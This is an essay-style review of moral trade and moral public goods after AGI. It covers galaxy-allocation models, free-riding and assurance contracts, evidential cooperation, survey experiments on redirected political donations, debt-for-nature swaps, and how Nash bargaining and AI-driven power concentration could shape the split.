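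Ord also considered people outside a trade, who may think it makes the world worse. He thought trade was unlikely to usually make things worse on the correct view, because people's moral views probably at least cluster near the truth. That is a reason to expect trade to do more good than harm, but if "no easy eutopia" is true, a view can be close to the truth and still miss most of the value. For example, two groups of utilitarians who were both slightly wrong about which experiences are best could be delighted with their bargain and achieve only a small fraction of the possible value.

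## Models of paying for goods that many people value a little

People with linear preferences often compete for the same galaxies, and one hybrid good can rarely satisfy many of them. But they may also each place a little value on a moral public good, such as an end to poverty or a universe with many happy people, no matter who pays for it. Each may care too little to pay for it alone, yet all may do much better by their own standards if everyone pays.

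### From private charity to taxes

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that someone distressed by poverty is just as glad to see it relieved when another person pays. People might therefore all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. Neighbours in a small community can press one another to give, but this is much harder in a large, impersonal society. Friedman opposed most government welfare programmes, but he accepted this argument as a reason for the state to set a minimum standard of living.

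Christiano, who coined the term "moral public goods", imagined a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar raises a peasant's welfare 10,000 times as much as a noble's. But a noble cares a millionth as much about each peasant as about himself, so giving a dollar away is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it.

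A tax on all the nobles gives the peasants $1,000 for every dollar it costs each noble, who values that $1,000 ten times as much as the dollar he lost. A noble who never gives to charity would therefore vote to raise the tax until the nobles' total income was about the same as the peasants'.

### A million galaxies

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor apply this reasoning to the far future in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and places no value on other people's simulations.

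Suppose each person values a galaxy filled with simulations of themselves at 1. Without an agreement, everyone fills their own galaxy this way and gets 1. If they all choose the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies, each worth 0.001 to them, for a total of 1,000. The gain grows with the number of people, whereas two equal parties can at most double their value with a hybrid good. Any group of more than 1,000 owners would benefit from this deal, even if nobody else joined.

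But each owner would do better still by holding back while the others contributed, which economists call the free-rider problem. The other 999,999 galaxies would give that owner 999.999, and their own simulations would add 1, for a total of 1,000.999. Everyone has the same reason to hold back, and if they all do, each ends up with 1 again.

### One ruler or ten billion people

To see how the distribution of wealth matters, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor give everyone the utility function

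u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what a person spends on ordinary needs and luxuries, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

An extra dollar of ordinary spending adds 1/(2√x) to a person's utility, while an extra dollar of simulations always adds 0.025. The two are equal when √x is 20, so people spend $400 on ordinary goods before they buy any simulations. A dollar that one person spends on the shared good adds only five trillionths to their utility, so nobody acting alone buys any. This is why the single ruler in the earlier example spent nothing on it. If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and do not coordinate, each spends $400 on ordinary goods and $9,600 on simulations.

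Now suppose that they agree to contribute equally. Each dollar a person pays comes with a dollar from everyone else, so it buys $10 billion of the shared good and adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to that person's utility. That is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, so they buy no simulations. They now stop spending on themselves when another dollar would add less than 0.05, instead of 0.025. Since 1/(2√x) equals 0.05 when x is $100, they each spend $100 on themselves and $9,900 on the shared good.

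| Who decides | Ordinary spending | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, which is less than double, while the share of the world's money that goes to the shared good rises from zero to 99%.

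The switch is also abrupt. People in this example value simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so an agreement among 4 billion of them would fund none of it. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible, so power might have to be spread among anywhere from thousands to billions of people. Once a group is large enough, nearly selfish people and devoted altruists would both give almost everything to the shared good.

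### When coordination or equality does not help

These results depend on people valuing both simulations and the shared good linearly. Suppose both have diminishing returns, so that each person's utility is √x + √g, where x now covers all private spending. A single ruler would divide the world's resources equally between private spending and the shared good. If 100 people had equal shares and did not coordinate, each would add to the shared good only until total spending on it matched their own private spending, so the good would receive about 1% of all resources. The ruler would spend more on it because he soon runs out of things worth buying for himself, while 100 people each have private wants to satisfy. With coordination, the same 100 people would spend 99% on the shared good.

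If private wants have a fixed limit, a ruler can spend more on a shared good than even coordinated people would. Suppose 100 people share 150 units of resources equally. For each person, the first unit of private spending is worth 1, any more is worth nothing, and each unit of the shared good is worth 0.005. If everyone agrees to contribute together, each unit a person gives returns 100 × 0.005, or 0.5, to that person. This is less than 1, so everyone satisfies their private wants first, leaving 50 units for the shared good. A ruler with the same preferences would keep one unit and spend the other 149 on the shared good.

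Coordination makes no difference if people always spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes. One explanation Forethought offers for this behaviour is that a person's selfish and moral sides bargain over the budget like two separate people. If both sides have diminishing returns of the same form, the split stays the same however cheap the shared good becomes. If the moral side has linear preferences and the selfish side has logarithmic ones, the moral share grows with wealth. In this model, the moral side cares about what the person gives rather than the total everyone gives, so the good is no longer strictly a public one.

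| Preferences | One ruler | Many people without coordination | Many people with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in the 10-billion-person example | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns to both goods (100 people) | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| A limit on private wants (100 people, 150 units) | 99% | 33% | 33% |
| A fixed 5% for moral causes | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The percentages are the share of resources that goes to the shared good. In these cases, coordination never reduces that share, but spreading power sometimes does. But the comparison favors rulers because it assumes they care about the shared good as much as everyone else. A real ruler might not care about it at all, while a large population is likely to include many people who do.

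Forethought also gives two theoretical reasons to expect linear preferences. First, some people think the value of doing good here does not depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies. Given some standard conditions, this is true only on views of population ethics where twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. Second, people whose concern for the total has diminishing returns may still value their own contribution almost linearly if the universe already contains far more good than they could ever add.

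### Why people might not pay voluntarily

Very capable AI could make contracts cheap to write and enforce, but people might still free-ride. According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. But Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that people must first decide whether to join the bargaining, and may stay away in the hope that others will pay. In their model, the outcome can range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even tiny transaction costs can upset the efficient one. When Hong and Lim (2016) tested this in experiments, groups fell short of full efficiency but did better than the theory predicted, especially the larger groups.

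An organiser also has to find out how much people value the good. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard account of this problem in 1954. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) explains that a dike protects everyone who lives behind it, so each resident does better by understating what it is worth to them. In a large group, one person's answer hardly ever decides whether the dike is built, so residents have little reason to admit that they value it highly.

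Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, study schemes that give people a reason to answer truthfully, leave nobody worse off for taking part and cover their own costs. The most such a scheme can collect grows only with the square root of the number of people, so a group 10,000 times larger can raise about 100 times as much. If the cost of the good grows faster than that, the chance of getting it falls towards zero as the group grows. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, finds a similar problem when a profit-seeking provider guards against the worst case. When the cost per person stays constant, large groups have an appreciable chance of getting the good only if nearly everyone values it highly.

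These results don't directly cover the galaxy example, because in that example a larger group also buys more of the good and each member has more to gain. Forethought modelled such cases separately, using assurance contracts, under which people pay only if enough others sign.

A contract that requires everyone's signature prevents free-riding, but it is fragile because a single refusal makes it fail. If each of a million people is 99.999% likely to sign, the chance that they all do is about one in 22,000. Lowering the threshold to 90% makes the contract less fragile but brings back the temptation to let others pay. In Forethought's model, 1,000 people can each promise $1 for a good they value 1% as much as their private spending, and the contract takes effect if 900 sign. The $900 raised would then be worth $9 to each person. If everyone decides at the same time and uses the same strategy,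 then in the better equilibrium each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs.

Larger groups do better if the relative value of the good stays the same, since they have more to gain. With 100 million people who value the good 0.1% as much as private spending, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it only 0.001% as much, it almost never succeeds, although success would give each person $900 of value for $1. An organiser could choose 90 million people by lottery and have the contract take effect only if all of them signed, but it would be as fragile as a unanimous contract.

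The economist Alexander Tabarrok invented the dominant assurance contract in 1998. It aims to make signing more attractive by paying signers a bonus if too few people sign. Marginal Revolution reports that this works in laboratory experiments. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, found that offering the bonus only to early contributors also helped. In *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a recorded talk from the Foresight Institute, Tabarrok explains that people should keep signing for the bonus until somebody takes the total over the threshold.

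Forethought replies that the bonus pays out only if the contract fails, whereas free-riders hope it will succeed without them. The bonus also has to be small compared with the contributions, or the organiser might as well spend the money on the good itself. The experiments are a reason not to dismiss the idea, but laboratory groups are far smaller than the populations in these models. Letting people sign over time, so they can see how many others have joined, might help more than the bonus. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor say that they have spent less time on schemes with several rounds, and that one of these might work.

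Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), rewards projects with many supporters. To calculate a project's funding, the organiser adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. A project that receives $1 from each of 100 people gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from a matching fund, while one that receives $100 from one person gets only that $100. It is unclear who would supply the matching fund without taxes.

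People can also cheat the fund by posing as several contributors or by backing each other's projects. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two people who each have a project and the same amount to invest. If each has $100 and puts $50 into each project, each project receives (√50 + √50)², or $200, so both people double their money at the fund's expense.

Advanced technology might make free-riding easier. If people expect an organiser to offer deals to everyone who cares about a good, they could edit their minds to stop caring about it. They would then refuse to pay, and the organiser would fund the good with other people's money. By their original values, that is the best outcome. But everyone has the same incentive, and if they all edit their values, nobody will pay for the good.

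An organiser who could verify what people used to value might commit in advance to a deal that includes everyone who ever cared about the good. Editing one's values would then backfire, because it would stop the deal. But people could try to edit their values before the organiser committed, so each side would have a reason to act first. Forethought suspects this problem may have no solution.

### Paying through taxes

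A vote for a tax gives people no such reason to hold back, because the tax binds everyone. In the 10-billion-person example, each person would rather keep their own $9,900 while the rest paid, but they can vote only for a utility of 505 with the tax or 260 without it. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely and having one government, or a few, that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. It warns against a future in which individuals have complete control of their resources, or in which millions of independent states have no way to make one another contribute. Social pressure would probably not be enough to make people contribute, since it works best in communities of hundreds or perhaps thousands.

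Taxes can also make people pay for something they abhor. Suppose 900,000 of the million galaxy owners value the shared good as before, while the other 100,000 dislike it just as much. If the state takes every galaxy, each member of the majority gets 1,000 and each member of the minority gets −1,000. Exempting the minority from the tax would hardly help them. They would keep their own galaxies, but the other 900,000 would still contain what they abhor, so each of them would get −899. A voluntary agreement among the majority would do them the same harm.

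An exemption would also bring back the free-rider problem, because people who valued the good could pretend to dislike it. Friedman worried that a majority might go from willingly taxing itself to help an unfortunate minority to taxing an unwilling minority for its own benefit. The only protection he could suggest was the "self-restraint and good will of the electorate". Constitutional limits might protect minorities better, but would also prevent the state from funding some goods that nearly everyone wants.

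### Cooperating with people one can never meet

Forethought also considers a way to fund shared goods without a government or contract, through evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an idea Oesterheld introduced in 2017. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, explain it with a game you play against an exact copy of yourself. Each of you can either take $1 or give the other $2. You cannot communicate, and you care only about your own money. Whatever your copy does, taking the dollar leaves you $1 better off. But your copy thinks exactly as you do, so if you give, your copy almost certainly gives too, and you both get $2 instead of $1.

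The universe may be large enough to contain enormous numbers of beings who reason somewhat as humans do but are too far away for us ever to affect or hear from. If so, a person's choices are evidence about theirs. If someone spends a dollar on a widely shared good, that suggests many distant beings are probably funding it too, and the person values that good wherever it exists. Spending the dollar on simulations of themselves has no such advantage, because it suggests that the distant beings are probably simulating themselves, which is of no use to that person.

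Forethought suggests that each dollar moved to the shared good could in this way correspond to more than $10³⁰ worth of that good. Nobody would have a reason to free-ride, because holding back would be evidence that others were too. Even a single ruler of the Earth would have a reason to contribute. The size of the effect depends on how many beings who decide in similar ways share the moral value, compared with how many share the private one. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree among themselves about the size, because beings who decide alike may also tend to have the same private values.

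Chi and Aldred illustrate the comparison with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each can produce $1 of what they value, or $3 divided equally among everyone's values. Suppose that your choice raises the probability of the same choice by 0.002 for agents with your values and by 0.001 for the rest. Your values gain about $21 if you choose the $1 and about $30 if you share. If the increase for the rest were only 0.0005, sharing would bring about $15. Halving both of the original increases would still leave sharing the better choice, so the better choice depends on how strongly your choice is connected to those of agents with different values, relative to those of agents who share yours.

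All this depends on evidential decision theory, a contested theory of rational choice that recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so it gives no reason to cooperate with beings one cannot affect. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that it would be foolish to cooperate with causal decision theorists, because they would not cooperate in return.

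Philosophers debate the two theories using Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theorists usually take only the closed box. Causal decision theorists take both, since their choice cannot change what is in the closed box. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of philosophers favoured taking one box and 39% favoured taking two. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory, 21% favoured one and 73% favoured two.

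Someone unsure which theory is right might still cooperate, because their choice matters far more if the evidential theory is correct. But they would then be committing vast resources based on a theory they may think is probably false.

Even people who accept the theory face practical problems. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) shows that the gains shrink as agents become less confident that others with different values exist. In one of his models with diminishing returns, halving that confidence cuts the gains to roughly a quarter of their original size. Agents who cannot talk must also settle independently on the same compromise, and a subgroup might gain more by leaving to make its own deal. A good that everyone values makes the compromise easier to find, but humans would have to guess what distant civilisations value.

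### What people would be paying for

Whether this makes the future better depends on what people fund together. They might agree to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, which Forethought gives as an example of something with no value. They might also agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than nothing. In such cases, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor would prefer that people had not coordinated and spent the money on themselves instead. They do not expect these cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. They also think if moral realism is true, many people might care at least a little about whatever is best impartially, which would make it a natural thing to fund together.

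However, people may gain more by coordinating with a smaller group whose values are closer to their own. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values a dollar spent on their nation 1% as much as a dollar spent on simulations of themselves, and a dollar spent on the universal good 0.01% as much. An agreement among a billion fellow nationalists multiplies the value of the nationalist's dollar by 10 million, while one among all 10 billion people multiplies it by only a million, so the nationalist joins the smaller group. Humanity might similarly fund societies of happy, human-like minds, even if other kinds of mind could get more joy or freedom from the same resources. Cooperation with distant aliens could correct for this bias, but the values shared by civilisations capable of it might mostly be survival, growth and knowledge, which need not be what is best.

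The shared good could also be worth less than what it replaced. Suppose that galaxies full of blissful copies of people would achieve 10% of the best feasible value, and galaxies full of the shared good only 1%. The deal in the million-galaxy example would then make the future a tenth as valuable, even though everyone involved would consider themselves a thousand times better off.

The same arithmetic applies to cruel goals. Suppose each of a million people slightly wanted wrongdoers to suffer forever, but valued simulations of themselves a thousand times more. Acting alone, none of them would spend anything on this punishment, but together they would have a reason to devote every galaxy to it.

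## Surveys and real cases of moral trade

In models of moral trade, people accept any deal that improves the world by their own standards. In practice, they might refuse because they distrust the other side or think it is wrong to bargain over their principles.

### Redirecting political donations

The Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc ran two survey experiments on about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. His paper *Moral Trade Under Polarization* reports them, and an earlier draft, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, describes them in detail. He pre-registered both studies, recording his predictions before he had the results.

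In the first study, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 to give to a political cause they supported and that they met Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite cause. In this scenario, a friend suggests that they both give the money to a charity they like instead, such as a children's hospital. The deal was accepted by 86.2% of the half who considered donations to the Democrats and Republicans, and by 73% of the half who considered donations to pro-choice and pro-life groups.

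These deals need a cause that both sides support. Pelc searched a national survey for issues on which people's views had little to do with their party, and found public health, animal welfare and conservation. He points out that such causes become rarer as more issues become partisan, so polarisation makes moral trade harder just when it would be most useful.

He designed the second study to make the deal less attractive. He surveyed only Democrats and Republicans, 2,139 in total, in the first four days of November 2024, at the end of the campaign. The money would go to public parks instead of a charity of the participants' choice. About 83% still accepted, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones.

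The deal was imaginary, so accepting it required no payment, and many of these people may never have considered giving $100 to a political party. Someone who would rather support a children's hospital gives up nothing by agreeing. The studies had no comparison group that could give the $100 to charity without a deal, so it is unclear how many of those who accepted were really trading.

Pelc's own model helps to show who was. Let γ be the value a person places on each dollar for their party, and α the value they place on each dollar for the shared cause. Each dollar for the other party costs them γ. If both people give $100 to their parties, the donations cancel out and the payoff is zero. The other outcomes are:

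- both keep the deal: 200α
- you cheat and the other person keeps it: 100γ + 100α
- you keep it and the other person cheats: 100α − 100γ

You have something real to trade only if you would give to your party without a deal, which is the case when γ is greater than α. But then you would also gain by cheating on a deal.

A deal that both sides keep is worth 200α to a person however strongly they feel about politics, but being cheated is worse for people with stronger feelings. Suppose α is 0.5. A person with a γ of 1 gains 100 if both sides keep the deal and loses 50 if the other side cheats, so they should accept unless the chance of being cheated is above about 67%. A person with a γ of 3 gains the same 100 but loses 250 if cheated, so they should refuse if that chance is above about 29%. This could explain why strong partisans were more reluctant, though Pelc suggests instead that they expected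 to give up more than a typical opponent would.

He also expected the deal to be more attractive when the opponent was more committed, since that opponent would be sacrificing more. But 83% of participants accepted when the opponent was "strongly committed" and 82% when the opponent was moderate. He thinks dislike of committed opponents may have cancelled out the attraction. A simpler explanation is that preventing a $100 donation to the other party is worth the same to you whoever would have made it.

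### Why people refuse

The first study also asked participants for the main reason they might think twice about the deal.

| Main concern | Party donations | Reproductive rights |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
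| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common concern about both deals. AI systems that could enforce agreements might remove that concern, but they would help less with objections to making the deal at all. For the reproductive rights deal, the two moral objections together made up 29% of answers, a larger share than distrust.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied objections of this kind in 2000. They used the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing a value people hold sacred, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In one experiment, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million on saving a boy's life. Readers condemned him for choosing the money, and they thought less of him for deliberating a long time even if he saved the boy. They were more forgiving of long deliberation when he had to choose between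 two boys, since both lives were sacred.

People who think about a taboo trade-off may also try to reaffirm the value it threatens, which Tetlock and colleagues called moral cleansing. Pelc thinks something similar happened in his first study. Half the participants first read a short explanation of vote trading, in which members of Congress agree to support each other's bills. He expected this to make moral trades seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept one. The explanation may have drawn their attention to the fact that they were bargaining over principles, or they may simply have disliked being compared to politicians.

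The effect was clear among people who judge actions mainly by duties, while the estimate was close to zero among those who judge them mainly by consequences. This difference fits a taboo, but the estimate for the second group is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as in the first.

The evidence that moral reasoning style affects willingness to trade is also weak. The abstract of Pelc's newest version lists it as a significant predictor, but in the earlier draft, people who focus on consequences were only slightly more willing in the first study, with low statistical confidence, and no more willing in the second. Most participants in the first study leaned towards duty-based reasoning, yet large majorities accepted trades, which supports Ord's view that moral trade is not only for consequentialists. Religion had a clearer effect in the second study, where atheists were more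 willing to trade and believers were less willing the more important religion was to them.

The newest abstract adds that trading may make people more tolerant of their opponents. The earlier draft found an increase in tolerance, but the increase was not statistically significant. Participants had only learned that an imaginary partner agreed to an imaginary deal, so a real exchange might have a larger effect.

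### Accepting a policy one opposes

Pelc's participants did not have to accept anything they opposed, because the two donations would have cancelled out anyway. Political compromises usually require people to accept something they oppose. In *Public Support for Cross-Issue Compromises in the U.S.*, Hopkins, Lendway and Sigler (2025) asked 5,250 Americans in four surveys about packages that combined a liberal policy on one issue with a conservative policy on another. For example, a package could open the Medicare health programme to everyone and make abortion illegal.

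People supported 47% of the packages, and 53.4% of the policies when asked about them separately. In the survey with the most representative sample, people who liked both halves of a package supported it 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the issue. Those who liked only one half supported it 18% to 44% of the time, closer to the 7% to 23% among people who liked neither.

When Hopkins and colleagues measured more precisely how much political activists cared about each policy, gains and losses had about the same effect, so the earlier result may not mean that losses weigh more heavily. As the theory of trade predicts, activists were much less supportive of a package if it went against them on the issue they cared about most, by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points on a four-point scale.

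Packages involving abortion, the death penalty or transgender athletes were no less popular than others once the researchers controlled for people's opinions of the policies. This is some evidence that taboos aren't a general barrier to compromise. However, earlier studies they cite found that people who see their position on an issue as a matter of right and wrong are less willing to compromise on it, whatever the issue.

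In two of the surveys, people who donated to campaigns were slightly less supportive of compromise than non-donors, while people who phoned voters or volunteered were more supportive. A market in political donations would need those donors to take part. Strong partisans were also more reluctant in Pelc's second study. If the same pattern held after AGI, the groups with the most to offer one another might be the hardest to bring to an agreement.

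Support for compromise in general poorly predicts support for a particular deal. In Gallup's *Compromise Remains Most Valued in D.C. Leaders*, Americans preferred leaders who compromise to leaders who stick to their beliefs by 47% to 24%. Hopkins and colleagues found that Democrats favored compromise in general much more than Republicans did, but the difference shrank or disappeared for specific packages. In the latest survey, though, people who had strongly opposed both halves of a package still supported the whole package 21% of the time, so some may have answered carelessly.

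Acceptance was much higher in Pelc's studies, probably because the deals differed in what people had to give up. Deals over distant galaxies could also differ in how much each side gives up, depending on how much it minds what the other does with its share.

### Offering the deal to real donors

RePledge was an attempt to build a real market for the trade that Pelc asked about. In *Repledge Advisory Opinion Request*, cofounder Eric Zolt (2015) asked the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, to confirm that the platform would be legal. The commission approved the request, after splitting 3–3 on an earlier one in 2012.

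Under RePledge, a platform described in the FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015), supporters of the two main presidential candidates would pledge money and each name a charity. If one side pledged $1,000 and the other $700, RePledge would send $1,400 to the charities and the remaining $300 to the candidate whose supporters had pledged more. It would place a hold on donors' credit cards until the end of each fundraising drive. This would largely prevent broken promises, the main worry in Pelc's survey. The platform never ran. Pelc reports that its founders lacked the money; they had estimated in 2012 that it would cost $2 million, mostly for a payment system.

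A later project called Pact tested demand by emailing campaign donors. Neyman reports in *Status update* that about 2,000 emails produced five survey responses, all from Democrats. Three respondents were interested, but only one of them wanted to hear when the platform was ready to take donations. Pact needed about five times that rate, or one such person for every 400 emails. Only about 12% of recipients opened the emails, so the result is better evidence of how hard donors are to reach than of what they think of the deal. One of Pact's founders later wrote in the discussion *Thoughts on the double impact project* that Pact ended mostly because it was nobody's first priority.

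Holding donors' money does not show what they would have done with it otherwise, which is the problem Ord calls counterfactual trust. For example, a donor who wants to give $100 to charity and doesn't care who wins the election could pledge it to whichever candidate is likely to be behind. All of that money would still go to charity, along with $100 from someone who had wanted to help the other candidate.

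The founders of DuelGood, a similar platform for opposing causes such as gun rights and gun control, asked for criticism in *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations*. One commenter warned that dishonest users have more reason to join than honest ones, because they give up nothing. The platform could discourage them by sending unmatched money to the political cause. But someone who already planned to give $500 to that cause and $500 to charity could pledge the first $500, see where it went, and send the other $500 to whichever hadn't received it.

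Such a market could also become harder to sustain as it grows. A commenter on the Double Impact project, another platform of this kind, imagined that supporters of each side pledge $1 billion and all of it goes to charity. A donor who then gave $1 million directly to one candidate would pay for the only advertising in the race. Each dollar given outside the deal has more influence as more people join, so a large market would need some way to stop people from giving outside it.

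### Paying to protect forests

Governments and conservation groups have gone further than individual donors. In 1987 Conservation International made the first debt-for-nature swap, in which a country protects nature in return for debt relief. It bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt for about 15 cents on the dollar and agreed to cancel it. According to USAID, the US government's aid agency, Bolivia promised to give the Beni Biosphere Reserve the strongest legal protection, add 3.7 million acres of protected land around it, and provide $250,000 in local currency to manage the area.

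Pelc counts this as moral trade between parties who both valued the forest, but to different degrees. Conservation International got far more protection than $100,000 would usually buy. Bolivia no longer owed the $650,000, though the low price of the debt suggests that lenders expected Bolivia to repay only a small part. The deal resembles a hoped-for trade in which people who care about digital minds would pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well, because in both cases one side acts on a moral conviction and the other mostly wants the money.

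Bolivia kept at least part of its promise. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Debt Swapping Furthers Conservation Cause in Forests of Ecuador, Costa Rica* reported that the swap had paid for a major expansion of the reserve. The deal pleased both the government and the conservationists, but it also affected Indigenous people who had not made it and who thought it had failed to protect their home. In 1990 they marched to La Paz to protest against the destruction of the forest and demanded a "complete restructuring" of its management plan, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indians Seek Revision Of Debt-for-Nature Swap*. Timber companies controlled 1.4 million acres of the Chimane Forest, part of which the swap covered.

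Dryden (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, counts 169 such swaps in 45 countries between 1987 and 2025, but says their effectiveness "remains poorly understood". The UN Environment Programme's *The Potentials for Debt-for-Climate and Nature Swaps in Latin America* (2026) credits recent deals with lowering debt payments and releasing money for climate projects. The campaign group Debt Justice, in *Debt-for-nature swaps reduce debt seven times less than debt restructurings*, says that Gabon's swap increased its debt by more than $66 million. *Macro-Fiscal Impact and Governance Dynamics in Ecuador's Debt-for-Nature Swaps*, a study of the Galápagos deal, found some progress, but also limited financial gains, high costs and less freedom for the government to manage its own debt and natural resources. The number of swaps shows that governments will agree to such trades, but it is weak evidence that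 both sides got what they expected.

The Amazon Fund, which Brazil set up in 2008, deals with the risk of broken promises by linking donations to results. Norway, its largest donor, pays after Brazil has reduced deforestation. Pelc sees this as a trade in which Norway values the forest more, relative to economic development, than Brazil does. He adds that Brazil might prefer Norway to share Brazil's priorities and spend more on relieving poverty.

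In 2019 Norway stopped paying into the Amazon Fund after a new Brazilian government dissolved the committees that ran it, and deforestation rose. A later government revived the fund in 2023. Paying only for results protected Norway's money, but it gave Norway no way to make Brazil keep to the arrangement. It is also unclear what Brazil would have done without the payments, because deforestation had begun falling in 2004, four years before the fund existed.

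Anyone who refused one of these deals ended up roughly where they started. Taylor would still have given $100 to the other side, Bolivia would still have owed its debt, and Brazil would have gone without Norway's money. Conservation International could not threaten to burn the forest if Bolivia said no, and Pelc's participants could not punish Taylor. People's willingness to trade in these cases may not extend to bargains where one side can punish the other for refusing.

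## Who would hold the bargaining power

A party's strength in a bargain comes largely from what it would have if the talks failed. Conservation International, for example, could have walked away from the deal over Bolivia's debt and lost little. After AGI, a few parties might do very well alone while most have nothing to fall back on.

### How the disagreement point sets the split

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what two rational parties would agree on. Each side's gain is what it gets from a deal minus its disagreement point, which is what it would get without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts this approach, which looks for something all the parties would agree to, with the utilitarian approach of choosing the option with the largest total utility. The utilitarian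 total doesn't depend on what anyone could get by refusing.

Suppose groups A and B are dividing 100 galaxies, and each group values every galaxy equally. If A would get a galaxies without a deal and B would get b, Nash's rule gives A the number x that maximises

(x − a)(100 − x − b).

Each group then receives its disagreement point plus half of whatever is left over.

| A without a deal | B without a deal | A's share of the deal | B's share of the deal |
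|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Each group keeps the same values in every row. In the last row, A can take everything by itself, so B has nothing to offer. A can also gain by worsening what B would get without a deal, which is how extortion works.

In a negotiation over the cosmos, people might not agree on what would happen if the talks failed. Present trends might continue, or there might be an arms race or a war, and each outcome would favour different groups. A group that wanted space left empty would be content for the talks to drag on for centuries, so it could demand large concessions in return for its consent.

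### Those who cannot bargain

A moral view that nobody with power holds is in B's position in the last row, and trade does nothing for it, even if it is correct. Farm animals can't bargain because they have no way to refuse a deal, and future people can't because they don't yet exist when others divide the resources they will need. Both benefit only if someone with power cares about them, and how much they get depends on that person's bargaining power. If the only advocate for a trillion future people owns one galaxy, the advocate has only that galaxy to trade on their behalf.

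Although digital minds might be able to speak for themselves, MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) predicts that AI companies will train them not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them and profiting from their work. MacAskill also expects almost all beings to be digital eventually. If each had a vote, they would soon have nearly all the voting power. Early legal decisions could therefore give digital beings almost no bargaining power or almost all of it.

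Digital minds might do badly even if they were allowed to bargain. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which proposers labelled human offered an average of 3.3 points to opponents labelled human and 2.4 to opponents labelled AI. Proposers labelled AI offered 3.2 and 2.6 respectively. The gap was somewhat smaller when the AI was presented as a delegate, but it remained. Players may have thought that a machine has no use for points, and they might treat a mind differently if they believed it was conscious.

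### Why AGI may concentrate power

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill gives three reasons to expect superintelligence to concentrate power. Human labour soon becomes worthless, so workers gain nothing by withholding it. Those who can spend the most on computing can buy more thinking than anyone else, whereas today even a billionaire can't hire an adviser vastly more intelligent than other people's. And one person could in principle have an army and an economy that obey only them, while dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

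A commenter replied that many people own investments, and mentioned a proposal for public funds that would hold shares in AI and robotics and pay dividends to citizens. Such funds could keep people rich after their wages disappeared, but the dividends would give them little bargaining power if whoever controls the machines could stop the payments.

Control of frontier AI is already concentrated. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies decide how AI systems use their discretion, and that only a few people, even at the leading companies, have primary responsibility for the systems' character. The hardware also comes from few places. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought,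 described a scenario to 80,000 Hours in which AI companies, chip companies and their host governments pull far ahead of everybody else.

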